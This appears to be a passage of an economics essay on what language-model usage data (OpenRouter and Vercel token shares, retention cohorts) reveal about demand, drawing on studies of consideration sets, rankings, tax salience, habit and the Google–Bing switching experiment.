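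Most companies also rely on one model. In the Azure data, slightly more than half used a single model in a given month of mid-2025, down from about three quarters two years earlier. Even among those using several, most sent over 90 percent of their tokens to one. An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), reported that using several models was common among apps. The later paper, which replaces it, interprets most such use as experimentation. If so, a large token count may reflect a few decisions that companies made months ago, when prices and rival models were different.

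New releases show usage following quality in some cases and price in others. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the old model lost about as many tokens as the new one gained. Price can't explain that shift, so it is fairly good evidence that many users thought the new model was better, although some apps may have switched for them. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 also won a huge share within a week, but xAI had subsidized it and made deals with coding apps, one of which offered it free. Usage of the other leading models continued on its previous trend, so few of their users seem to have left. Their shares fell because total usage had grown.

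### Were open models underused?

In 2025 open models were far cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, yet most tokens went to closed models. Demirer and colleagues put the discount at about 87 percent in their regression and about 90 percent in their summary. Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Aubakirova and colleagues, using OpenRouter's internal records, described a share of roughly 30 percent as an equilibrium.

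Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, considered the heavy use of closed models a costly mistake. According to MIT Sloan, they found that open models reach about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release and cost 87 percent less to run. They estimated that switching from closed to open models where that made sense could cut spending by more than 70 percent, saving about \$25 billion a year worldwide. ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* reports that closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue in their OpenRouter data. These shares imply that customers paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

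The saving is real only if the open models would have done the buyers' work about as well as their test scores suggest. Demirer and colleagues offer two other explanations for the low share: the index may miss important capabilities, or customers may value open models less because of privacy concerns, limited support or a less familiar brand. Some of those concerns may be mistaken, but a company that needs help when the service fails does benefit from paying for support. Market shares can't show whether the saving is real, because a buyer who pays six times as much may know about a difference that tests miss, or may never have tried the alternative.

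### The reversal in 2026

Open models then overtook closed ones. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which compiles OpenRouter's daily counts for the ten largest developers, shows closed models ahead by 60 to 40 in March 2026 and open models ahead by the same margin in mid-June. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written summary of the Hugging Face announcement, reports that the open share of OpenRouter tokens rose from 26.8 to 71.7 percent in the year to November. The starting figure is close to Demirer and colleagues' figure for December 2025. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* is also consistent with this shift. In one week of early December 2026, the only OpenAI and Anthropic models in the top ten were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which together accounted for 17 of the top ten's 147 trillion tokens.

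A similar reversal happened at Vercel, which hosts web applications and also passes requests to many models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models accounted for 11 percent of Vercel's tokens in April, 29 percent in June and 62 percent on 22 August. By October their share had passed 70 percent, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

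The 30 percent share was evidently not an equilibrium, and customers who avoided open models in 2025 did not have a fixed aversion to them. Customers eventually moved towards the cheaper product, as Nagle and Yue can point out, but open models also improved during the year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so by late 2026 the best of them probably outperformed the closed models that customers had preferred a year before. If a task needs only a certain level of quality, cheap models will eventually reach it, and customers who switch then may have been right to wait. The reversal fits this explanation as well as it fits underuse.

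Spending data give some reason to doubt that the shift was mainly the reallocation Nagle and Yue had in mind, which would have reduced total spending. But OpenRouter's paid spending rose 7.6-fold between January and November, and closed models' token counts were still growing when they lost the lead in spring. Much of the change therefore seems to have come from new work that went to cheap models. The pattern may have changed by November, when EconoTimes reported that paid tokens had risen 39 percent in four weeks with almost no increase in spending. Existing work may have moved to cheaper models, though price cuts would have the same effect.

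Customers also continued to pay heavily for closed models. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open models processed 56 percent of Vercel's tokens in August but received only 14 percent of estimated spending. Closed models received the other 86 percent, either because they have advantages worth paying for or because customers are slow to switch. A researcher could find out which by giving the same tasks to both kinds of model and having people judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

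Both services also miss a lot of closed-model use. OpenRouter's figures, for example, exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from developers, which is how many people use Claude and ChatGPT. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The direction of change is clear on both platforms, but their data can't establish a market-wide share.

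### Tokens, spending and users

The choice between counting tokens, dollars and users can also change which model comes first. Suppose 100 people each use one of three models.

| Model | Users | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, \$3 per million tokens | 30 | 60 million (12%) | \$180 (67%) |
| Q, \$0.30 per million tokens | 20 | 300 million (60%) | \$90 (33%) |
| R, free | 50 | 140 million (28%) | \$0 |

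R has the most users, Q the most tokens and P the most revenue. These measures also differ in practice. In June 2026, when open models had 29 percent of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used any open model, according to Constellation Research. A fairly small group of heavy users may therefore have produced much of the open share.

Tokens are a poor unit of value because a model can use more of them without doing more for the user. Its answers may be longer, and many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The counts that Aubakirova and colleagues used include this reasoning, so a one-line answer can register as 5,000 tokens.

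Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, widen the gap. At each step an agent typically resends everything that has happened so far. If each step adds $k$ tokens, then $n$ steps require

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step, a model that finishes in 20 steps uses 210,000 tokens, while one that needs 40 steps uses 820,000. The less efficient model appears almost four times as popular although both completed one task. It could still be cheaper. At Q's price its run would cost \$0.25, compared with \$0.63 for the shorter run at P's price, so choosing it might be sensible. But its larger token count would be a sign of inefficiency, not of greater value.

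Spending share corrects for part of this, because it gives more weight to tokens that customers paid more for. But it is biased towards expensive products. If a seller raises its price by 10 percent and loses 5 percent of its sales, its revenue rises by 4.5 percent even though the product hasn't improved. Spending share also ignores free models, however useful they are. A free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked ninth on OpenRouter in early December 2026, with 4.56 trillion tokens in a week and no revenue. Published figures may not reflect actual payments either. Databricks, whose AI Index reports both token and "wallet" shares for its corporate customers, calculates wallet share from list prices.

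Subscriptions distort all three measures. A programmer on a flat monthly plan pays nothing extra for another request, so she may use the model for things she would not pay for individually. If the developer sells the plan at a loss, her tokens would cost more at list price than she pays. OpenRouter's figures omit her usage but include all of a colleague's identical requests made through OpenRouter.

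## When does usage follow what people notice?

People can't choose a product they haven't noticed, however good or cheap it is. Economists call the options that a person actually notices and weighs before choosing her consideration set. To find a product's market share, we can multiply the chance that people consider it by the chance that they choose it once they do:

$$\text{share} = \Pr(\text{considered}) \times \Pr(\text{chosen once considered}).$$

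If 90 percent of people notice an app and 20 percent of those pick it, its share is 18 percent. If only 30 percent notice a rival but half of those pick it, the rival's share is 15 percent. The first app leads even though the rival attracts a larger fraction of the people who notice it. If everyone noticed both apps, the rival would probably lead, but its share might be less than half because some of its current users may never have seen the first app.

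Shares alone can't separate how many people notice an app from how many of those people pick it. An app that 36 percent of people notice, and that half of those pick, also has an 18 percent share. Berry's method of inferring mean utility from shares assumes that everyone considers every product, so it underestimates the appeal of products that few people notice. Arena mostly avoids this problem by showing each voter exactly two answers, although the answers' length and formatting may still affect the vote.

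### Inferring attention from price changes

Researchers sometimes use surveys or eye tracking to find out what people considered, but most sales records come with neither. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how to estimate consideration from choices and prices alone. In standard discrete-choice models, as many customers switch from product A to product B when A's price rises by a dollar as switch from B to A when B's price rises by a dollar, because in both cases the customers who switch are those for whom A and B were nearly tied.

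Inattention breaks this symmetry. Suppose most of an insurer's customers renew their plan without looking at others unless its price rises enough to make them shop around. A price increase then drives customers away both by making the plan worse value and by prompting more of them to compare. But customers who aren't comparing plans don't react when a rival changes its price.

In the simplest version of the method, a share $\mu$ of customers compare all the plans, and the rest keep their current one, plan 0. The share who compare depends only on plan 0's price, $p_0$. If $s_0$ and $s_j$ are the market shares of plan 0 and a rival $j$, and $p_j$ is the rival's price, then

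$$\frac{\partial \ln \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right].$$

The bracket measures the asymmetry. Suppose the rival has a 10 percent share, and adding a dollar to plan 0's price raises that share by 0.8 percentage points, while adding a dollar to the rival's price raises plan 0's share by only 0.3 points. The difference is 0.5 points, which is 5 percent of the rival's share, so the extra dollar on plan 0 made about 5 percent more people compare plans.

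This calculation gives changes in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would compare plans if plan 0 became expensive enough, and they work backwards from there. If a quarter of customers compare plans at the current price, the rival's 10 percent share means that 40 percent of those who compared chose it. In another version of the method, each product's chance of being noticed depends on its own price.

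The method relies on several assumptions. A one-dollar price increase has to matter equally whichever product it applies to, and attention has to respond to price, or there will be no asymmetry to measure. Unmeasured influences on whether people notice a product must be unrelated to unmeasured influences on whether they like it. An advertising campaign the researcher can't see would violate this assumption if it made a phone both better known and more desirable. The researcher also needs price changes that are unrelated to quality, as in any estimate of demand. With enough products, the asymmetries outnumber the unknowns, so the researcher can test whether the model fits.

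Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tried the method on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. A computer showed them random subsets of ten goods at random prices, and each student received one of their choices. The researchers then estimated preferences without the record of which goods each student had been shown, and compared the results with estimates that used it.

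| | Plain logit, assuming students saw all ten goods | Consideration model | Logit using the goods actually shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one dollar on utility | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Appeal of one rarely shown good | −1.41 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Appeal of one often shown good | −0.32 | −0.71 | −0.41 |

Plain logit treated the rarely shown good as unpopular, although students liked it when they saw it. It also greatly underestimated students' sensitivity to price, because the researchers had made expensive goods more likely to appear. The consideration model corrected both errors, but its estimates for individual goods were imprecise. The researchers had chosen which goods to show using the same kind of model they later fitted, so the experiment shows that the method can recover attention of this kind, but not that ordinary shoppers' attention works this way.

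### The order of a list

Researchers can measure the effect of prominence more directly by changing it themselves. Search engines try to put the most relevant links first, so people might click the top link because it is relevant or because it is at the top. To separate these explanations, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes while they searched Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more.

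In a second round, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. In 36 cases from the swapped lists, judges rated the second link as more relevant than the first. Students clicked only the first link in 10 of these cases and only the second in 7. When judges rated the first link as more relevant, students clicked only the first in 15 cases and only the second in 1. Students therefore responded to relevance, but they also favoured whatever came first. The samples were small, with usable eye-tracking data for only 16 students in this round.

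Joachims and colleagues also found a way to get reliable information from clicks. People mostly read a list of results from the top, so someone who clicks the third link has probably seen the first two. The researchers counted such a click as a preference for the third link over the two skipped, and drew no conclusion about the links below it. In the first round, these inferred preferences agreed with the judges 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent agreement between judges.

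*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016), a doctoral thesis, used a much larger experiment at the travel site Expedia. Across 166,036 searches, some customers saw hotels in Expedia's usual order and others saw them in random order. In the random lists, customers were more likely to click hotels near the top, but once they had clicked a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it. In the usual lists, position was also related to bookings after a click, because Expedia puts more relevant hotels higher.

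Without the random lists, an analyst would have overestimated the effect of position. Ursu estimated it at \$2.64 on average, whereas earlier studies without an experiment gave estimates as high as \$35. Ursu also looked at advertisements for unnamed discount hotels, which sometimes took up a slot and pushed the hotels below them down. Customers clicked the hotels that were pushed down less often, although nothing else about them had changed. Ursu concluded that a low position makes a hotel harder to find but doesn't make customers expect it to be worse.

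Google's users favoured the first of two links even when they had looked at both, while Expedia's customers ignored position once they had opened a hotel's page. This may be because a hotel page contains far more information than a search result, and because a bad booking has worse consequences than a bad click. If so, purchases made after inspecting several options are better evidence of what people like than clicks are. Total bookings still depend on position, however, because it affects which hotels customers open and therefore which ones they choose among.

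### Recommendations on Netflix

Recommendations are harder to study than a fixed list, because a site recommends each title to the people most likely to enjoy it. These people would watch the title more than others do even without the recommendation. Netflix subscribers also pay nothing extra to watch a title, so researchers can't use price changes to measure its appeal.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of about 2 million American Netflix users among roughly 7,000 titles over 35 days. In their model, a title's utility combines its fit with the user's viewing history, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and a random term. Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn from the results, so two users with the same history can see different ones. The researchers used this variation to separate fit from the bonus.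 They assumed that, after accounting for all the user data available to the recommender, the remaining differences in recommendations were unrelated to taste.

They tested the model with a separate experiment in which Netflix made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so for randomly chosen groups of about a million users each. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts, which is good evidence that the model captures the effect of recommendations fairly well.

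Recommending a title to an average user roughly tripled the chance that she would watch it. The researchers then compared users who received a recommendation for a title with average users who did not, and split the difference in their chances of watching it into three parts.

| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| The chosen users were more likely to watch the title anyway | 51.3% |
| The effect a recommendation would have on an average user | 6.8% |
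| The extra effect it had on the chosen users | 41.9% |

About half of the difference would therefore have existed without the recommendation. The other half depended on it, but mostly because Netflix had picked users who were likely to respond. The last two figures depend partly on the form of the model, which gives every user the same bonus for a given title and position. In a logit model, the same bonus adds more percentage points to a 1 percent chance of watching than to a 0.01 percent chance, so users who already lean towards a title will appear to respond more.

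The researchers also estimated that engagement would fall by 16 percent if Netflix recommended titles at random, and by 12 percent if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone. All of them had worked for Netflix as employees or contractors, but they declined to draw precise conclusions about users' welfare. A recommendation might help someone find a film she loves or only save her from looking for a better one, and the model treats both as a bonus.

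### Popularity that feeds on itself

Popularity can also make a product more noticeable, so that an early lead grows. In a single market, it is hard to know whether a hit was bound to succeed, because nobody can rerun the market to see whether it would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by creating several markets at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

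The first version of the experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, while the second showed participants who could see the download counts a single column with the most popular song at the top. In both versions, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds, even though every world had the same songs and a similar audience. Both effects were stronger with the sorted list, although some of the increase may have come from the songs' positions rather than the download counts.

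Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent participants. This measures its appeal to that audience, since nobody judged the songs by an outside standard. The most appealing songs rarely did badly in any world, and the least appealing rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. A hit is therefore unlikely to be one of the worst songs, and a flop one of the best, but the chart is only weak evidence that the top song is better than the tenth.

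*Leading the Herd Astray* describes another such experiment, with 12,207 participants. The researchers showed false download counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this was not true of the market as a whole.

Developers who use OpenRouter can see a similar chart, which ranks models by the number of tokens they process. The chart may help the top models stay at the top. To measure this, OpenRouter could hide the ranking from a random group of new customers and compare the models they choose with those chosen by new customers who see it.

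People nonetheless have good reasons to follow rankings. In the unaltered Google lists that Joachims and colleagues studied in their second round, judges found the first link more relevant than the second in 36 cases, less relevant in 20 and equally relevant in 29, so clicking the first link without much thought was a sensible way to save time. Ursu estimated that listing hotels by their expected appeal to customers would be worth an average of \$28.69 to each customer, and that at least 40 percent of this benefit would come from easier searching.

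Popularity is most informative when many people have chosen independently. If 900 of a song's 1,000 downloads came from people who would have downloaded whatever was at the top of the list, the total is about as much evidence of the song's appeal as 100 independent downloads. An analyst who sees only the total can't tell how many people were following the crowd.

### Overlooking part of the price

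Buyers can also overlook features of a product they are already considering, including part of its price. In most American shops, the shelf price excludes sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. The tax is therefore less salient than the shelf price, meaning it attracts less attention. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether this affects what people buy. For three weeks in 2006, they added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories in a Californian supermarket. Customers paid the same 7.375 percent tax with or without the tags.

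Sales of these products fell by 7.6 percent compared with other toiletries in the shop and with the same products in two other shops. The researchers estimated the price elasticity at about −1.59, so a visible price increase of 7.375 percent would have cut sales by about 11.7 percent. Since showing the tax reduced sales by about 65 percent of that amount, shoppers must previously have been responding to only about 35 percent of the tax. Ignorance was not the main reason, since the typical grocery shopper they surveyed knew whether the tax applied for seven out of eight products.

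The sudden appearance of 750 new tags might have put customers off, so the researchers also studied beer sales across American states from 1970 to 2003. Beer carries an excise tax, which shops include in the posted price, and a sales tax, which they usually add at the till. An excise tax increase that raised the price by 1 percent reduced consumption by about 0.87 percent, while an equivalent sales tax increase reduced it by at most 0.20 percent. Part of the gap arises because sales tax also raises the price of other goods, but adjusting for this raised the sales tax figure only to 0.33 percent. The difference persisted after three years. In an online shopping experiment with 2,998 consumers, reported in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones also found that people underreact to sales tax on average.

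These results complicate the search for price changes unrelated to quality. An analyst who used changes in sales tax to study the supermarket's toiletries would estimate an elasticity of about −0.56 instead of −1.59, even though the tax changes what people pay without changing the product. Estimates of consumer surplus divide by price sensitivity, so she could overstate the products' dollar value almost threefold. Language-model prices may cause a similar problem if customers compare prices per token and overlook how many tokens each model uses.

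### What informed buyers choose

One way to find out whether people are overlooking something is to compare their choices with those of experts. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of CVS, a pharmacy chain that sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for \$6.29 and 100 of its own for \$1.99. Both had the same dose and active ingredient, and CVS told customers to compare them. Customers who bought Bayer might have had a good reason, such as greater reliability, or might have wrongly believed that it worked better.

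The researchers combined American households' purchase records from 2004 to 2011 with surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. National brands made up 26 percent of the average household's headache remedy purchases, but only 9 percent of pharmacists'. Pharmacists earn more than most people, so the researchers compared households with similar incomes and demographics that shopped at the same chain, in the same area and in the same quarter. Pharmacists and doctors were still 15 percentage points more likely to choose the shop's own brand. The effect of expertise was also sizable among people who were not working, so free samples at work don't explain it. Among shoppers who knew all the active ingredients and believed that shop brands were just as safe, occupation made little difference.

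This comparison measures non-experts' mistakes only if experts and non-experts would benefit equally from the branded product. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail for painkillers because of the placebo effect. If someone's headache goes away faster because she trusts Bayer, telling her the two products are the same could make her worse off.

Chefs bought shop brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the average household. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only about 2 percent on average. A lack of expertise therefore can't explain most of the popularity of branded food.

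## Does retention show satisfaction or habit?

People who return to a product already know it, so they may return because they are satisfied with it. They may also return because they are used to it, because leaving is a nuisance, or because they never think about it. In the last three cases, past use itself makes further use more likely. Economists call this effect state dependence and distinguish it from heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences in what people like.

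Around 1980, the economist James Heckman set out the problem of telling the two apart in his work on employment. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment may have damaged their prospects, for instance by eroding their skills, or their prospects may have been poor all along. In the first case, a temporary job would help them for years, and in the second it would help only while it lasted. Records of who was out of work, and when, can look the same in both cases.

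### Why retention rises by itself

Suppose 1,000 people start using an app. The app suits the work of 300 of them. These are the regulars, and each month they stay with probability 0.95. The other 700 are samplers, who stay with probability 0.50. Each person's probability stays the same, and nobody who leaves comes back.

| Month | Users at the start | Regulars among them | Share who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
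| 1 | 1,000 | 30% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 635 | 45% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 446 | 61% | 77.3% |

A manager who saw the last column might conclude that people grow more attached to the app the longer they use it. In fact nobody has grown more attached. The samplers leave faster, so regulars make up more of those who remain. In general, if a share $w_k$ of the original users stay each month with probability $s_k$, retention in month $t$ among those still present is

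$$r_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k^{\,t}}{\sum_k w_k s_k^{\,t-1}},$$

which never falls from one month to the next, whatever the mix of people. Rising retention among survivors is therefore what we should expect even without any habit. Falling retention is more informative, because it means that something has changed, such as the arrival of a better rival.

The same figures would arise if all 1,000 people were identical and habit alone made them more likely to stay, with a probability of 63.5 percent in the first month, 70.2 percent in the second and 77.3 percent in the third. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, but the company could run an experiment in which it paid a random group of new users to stay through the first month, so that none of them left. If people differ and never change, 70 percent of the group would still be samplers, and 63.5 percent of the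 group would stay in the second month. If use builds attachment, 70.2 percent of the group would stay that month.

Researchers who can't run this experiment look for a temporary event, unrelated to taste, that changed what people used, and check whether the change outlasts the event.

### Discounts, new employees and a strike

Temporary discounts can help researchers distinguish habit from lasting tastes. When a brand of margarine goes on sale, some households that normally buy another brand try it. If only lasting tastes mattered, these households would switch back when the sale ended, but if buying a brand makes people more likely to buy it again, some will keep buying it. Researchers can look for this in panel data, which record many purchases by the same households.

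*State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) found that households were more likely to choose a brand they had bought before, even after allowing flexibly for differences in taste. The paper also ruled out temporary tastes as the explanation, as when someone on a diet buys low-fat margarine for three months and then stops. The evidence favoured a form of loyalty, in which buying a brand makes people like it more, over the possibilities that households were avoiding the effort of searching or were still learning about the brands. Such a household is satisfied with its margarine partly because it has a habit of buying it.

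The size of the effect is harder to establish. Every household already has a usual brand when a panel begins, and that brand reflects its tastes. A researcher who treats that initial brand as random will misjudge how much past purchases matter. Using simulations and real shopping panels, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues found in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (2019) that simple, popular ways of handling this problem can make the estimated effect wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even when the panel is fairly long.

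Researchers can also compare existing customers with newcomers who face the same options but have no past choice to keep. *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (Handel, 2014) describes a study of about 8,000 employees at a large American firm over six years. Midway through, the firm replaced most of its health plans and required everyone to choose a plan. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan. The extra cost of the more comprehensive coverage then rose by \$2,000.

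Employees who joined that year had to choose a plan at the new prices, while those who had joined a year earlier could keep the plan they had chosen at the old prices. The two groups, each of about 1,500 people, were almost identical demographically, but the newer employees were much less likely to have comprehensive coverage. Since the groups presumably had similar tastes, many of the earlier group must have kept plans they would no longer have chosen. Handel used a model of health risk and risk aversion to estimate that this inertia cost employees an average of \$2,032 a year.

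The comparison between the two groups is strong evidence of inertia, but the dollar figure depends more on the model. The figure also combines two causes, because some employees may never have looked at the new prices, while others may have looked and decided that switching was too much trouble. Handel calculated that cutting inertia by three quarters would have made employees worse off on average, by the equivalent of 8 percent of premiums, because healthier people would have left the comprehensive plan, pushing up its price until few could sensibly buy it.

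Forced trials come closest to the ideal experiment. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike on the London Underground closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who commuted on every non-strike weekday over four weeks. One commuter travelled from Richmond to St James's Park every morning until both stations closed. They went from North Sheen to Waterloo instead, found the journey shorter and more predictable, and never returned to the old route.

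Among the 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, those who deviated during it were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to use a different route on the last day of the data. The difference was 2.6 points between people whose usual station had closed and people whose station had stayed open.

Larcom and colleagues prefer the larger figure, because the comparison based on closed stations misses anyone whose route was blocked in the middle. But some people may have changed routes during the strike for unrelated reasons, such as a new workplace, that could have continued afterwards. This objection applies less to the smaller figure. On either figure, most commuters went back to their old route, and a small minority had been making a worse journey every day than they needed to. Their perfect retention on the old route could not have identified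 them. The strike lasted only two days, so a new habit is an unlikely explanation for the change.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

These studies show that past choices affect later ones, but they don't fully separate the reasons. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment designed to separate them for Google, which handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google had behaved anticompetitively, and the company spends \$26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android phones. Google replies that people use it because it is better and that competitors are one click away.

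The researchers recruited American desktop users in spring 2024 and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for about two months. The final sample had 1,461 people, 96 percent of whom mainly used Google. Microsoft's Bing was the only alternative in the study. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's later share of the group's searches |
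|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 2% |
| Switch bonus | Paid them to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default change | Paid them to make Bing their default for two days, then did nothing more | 40% |

Active choice removes inattention, because people have to consider the question, and it removes nearly all the effort of switching. If inattention or effort had been keeping many people on Google against their wishes, those people would have switched, but only 1.2 percent chose Bing. So nearly all of Google's users wanted to stay, at least given what they believed about Bing.

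Among Bing users, however, Google's share of searches rose from 4 to 18 percent when the researchers asked them to choose a search engine. Bing is the default on Microsoft's Edge browser, and some of these people had apparently never got round to changing it. The group had only 32 people, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that staying with Bing was weaker evidence of satisfaction than staying with Google.

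The switch bonus gave people experience of the alternative. The researchers offered \$1, \$10 or \$25 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and Bing's share during that time was 31, 64 and 74 percent respectively. Many people therefore cared very little which search engine they used, though about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at \$25. When the payments ended and the researchers asked everyone to choose again, 33 percent of those who had switched kept Bing. People in the active choice group had faced the same question without having tried Bing, so trying it must have made the difference.

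Before the trial, Google users rated Google well above Bing for overall quality, and two weeks of using Bing closed about a third of the gap. In a later survey of people who had kept Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it (they could give more than one reason). Allcott and colleagues treat both as an increase in how much people value Bing, and find that their main predictions hardly depend on which it was. The difference matters for interpreting retention, though, because people who found Bing better than expected had been loyal to Google partly because of a false belief. Those who got used to Bing formed a new habit in two weeks, and may have preferred Google at first out of habit too.

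The default change shows the effect of inattention. Of the people offered \$10, 81 percent agreed to make Bing their default for two days. They could then switch back to Google at any time, but nobody reminded them. Among those who had switched to Bing, its share was 66 percent after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. In the switch bonus group, where people had to choose again, the corresponding final share was 35 percent.

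The 11-point gap probably understates the effect of inattention. Two days is a smaller commitment than two weeks, so the default change offer attracted more people, presumably including some who liked Google more. The people who accepted it also didn't have to use Bing for as long. In the survey, 42 percent of those who still used Bing said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38 percent said they preferred it. A company looking only at Bing's records would have counted both groups as retained customers.

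Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model of demand and estimated that 34 percent of users are persistently inattentive (95 percent confidence interval 20 to 41 percent). They estimated the cost of switching, spread over time, at 0.4 cents per two weeks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before trying Bing, the typical user of Google's Chrome browser would have needed to be paid \$3.20 to use it for two weeks. After trying it, they would have needed \$2.99. This 21-cent difference noticeably affects market shares only because so many people are close to indifferent between Google and Bing.

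Although a third of users never pay attention, asking them to choose a search engine led only about 1 percent of Google's users to switch, because most inattentive Google users already had the one they would have picked. A person can stay out of habit and also be satisfied, so evidence that people don't reconsider a product doesn't by itself show that they would prefer another.

The experiment also tested how much retention responds to quality. For half of the people offered \$10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, putting the worst at the top. Users noticed the drop in quality, rating Bing lower and clicking the top result much less often. But after the trial, Bing's share was only about 3.4 percentage points lower than among people who saw the normal results, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points.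 Retention seems fairly insensitive to search quality, at least over a few weeks.

According to the model, if nobody faced switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent, still far behind Google's, and users would gain an average of \$6 a year. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but cost users an average of \$73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. Bing's retention would then be high even though many of its users were worse off.

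These estimates come from desktop users who take online surveys for money, and changing the default may be harder on a phone. Microsoft supplied data for another part of the study. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

### Launch cohorts on OpenRouter

No comparable experiment exists for language models, so the evidence comes mostly from records of who stayed. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they first used each model, and counted a user as retained in any later month she used it again, even after a gap. Most groups shrank quickly, but a few lasted. About 40 percent of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, a far larger share than among people who started later.

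Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect, after Cinderella. In their account, some customers have valuable work that no existing model can do. When a new model can do it, they build their systems around that model and stay, while later arrivals mostly have needs that other models already meet. The researchers conclude that a lasting early group is a sign of a real advance in capability, and they recommend the pattern to investors as a possible predictor of lasting advantage. Three of the five researchers worked for OpenRouter and two for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm.

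Differences between early and late users could produce the same pattern. People who adopt a model in its first month may be professional developers with steady work, while later users may include more people who are just curious. Suppose everyone is either a regular or a sampler, with the same probabilities of staying as before. If half of the launch group are regulars, 40 percent will remain after five months, compared with 11 percent of a later group in which only a tenth are regulars. The model suits each kind of user equally well in both groups, so the difference in retention comes entirely from who signed up.

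Every group of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick users shrank quickly, including the earliest. This is some evidence against the idea that early adopters stay simply because they are more loyal people, since the launch groups for every model should then have lasted. The model itself, or the kind of people it attracts, must also matter. A model launched as the best available may attract developers with a difficult problem to solve, while a cheap model may attract people who want to try it for an afternoon.

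Timing also complicates the comparison. When new models came out in the autumn, people who had started in September were in their first weeks and hadn't built much around the old model, while people who had started in May had used it for several months. If the May group was more likely to stay, the old model might have suited them better, or they might have had more time to become dependent on it. Retention curves can't separate these explanations, because the groups differ in starting date, in length of use when a rival appeared, and probably in the kinds of people they include.

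*The Cinderella "Glass Slipper" Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) attributes retention partly to the difficulty of switching, including retraining, engineering work, the risk of lower quality and "mental habits". But the same essay notes that developers can switch models with a simple change to their code, and the longer study takes the rapid growth of new open models as a sign of "low switching friction". Both could be true of different customers, since a hobbyist can change one line of code while a bank may have to repeat months of testing.

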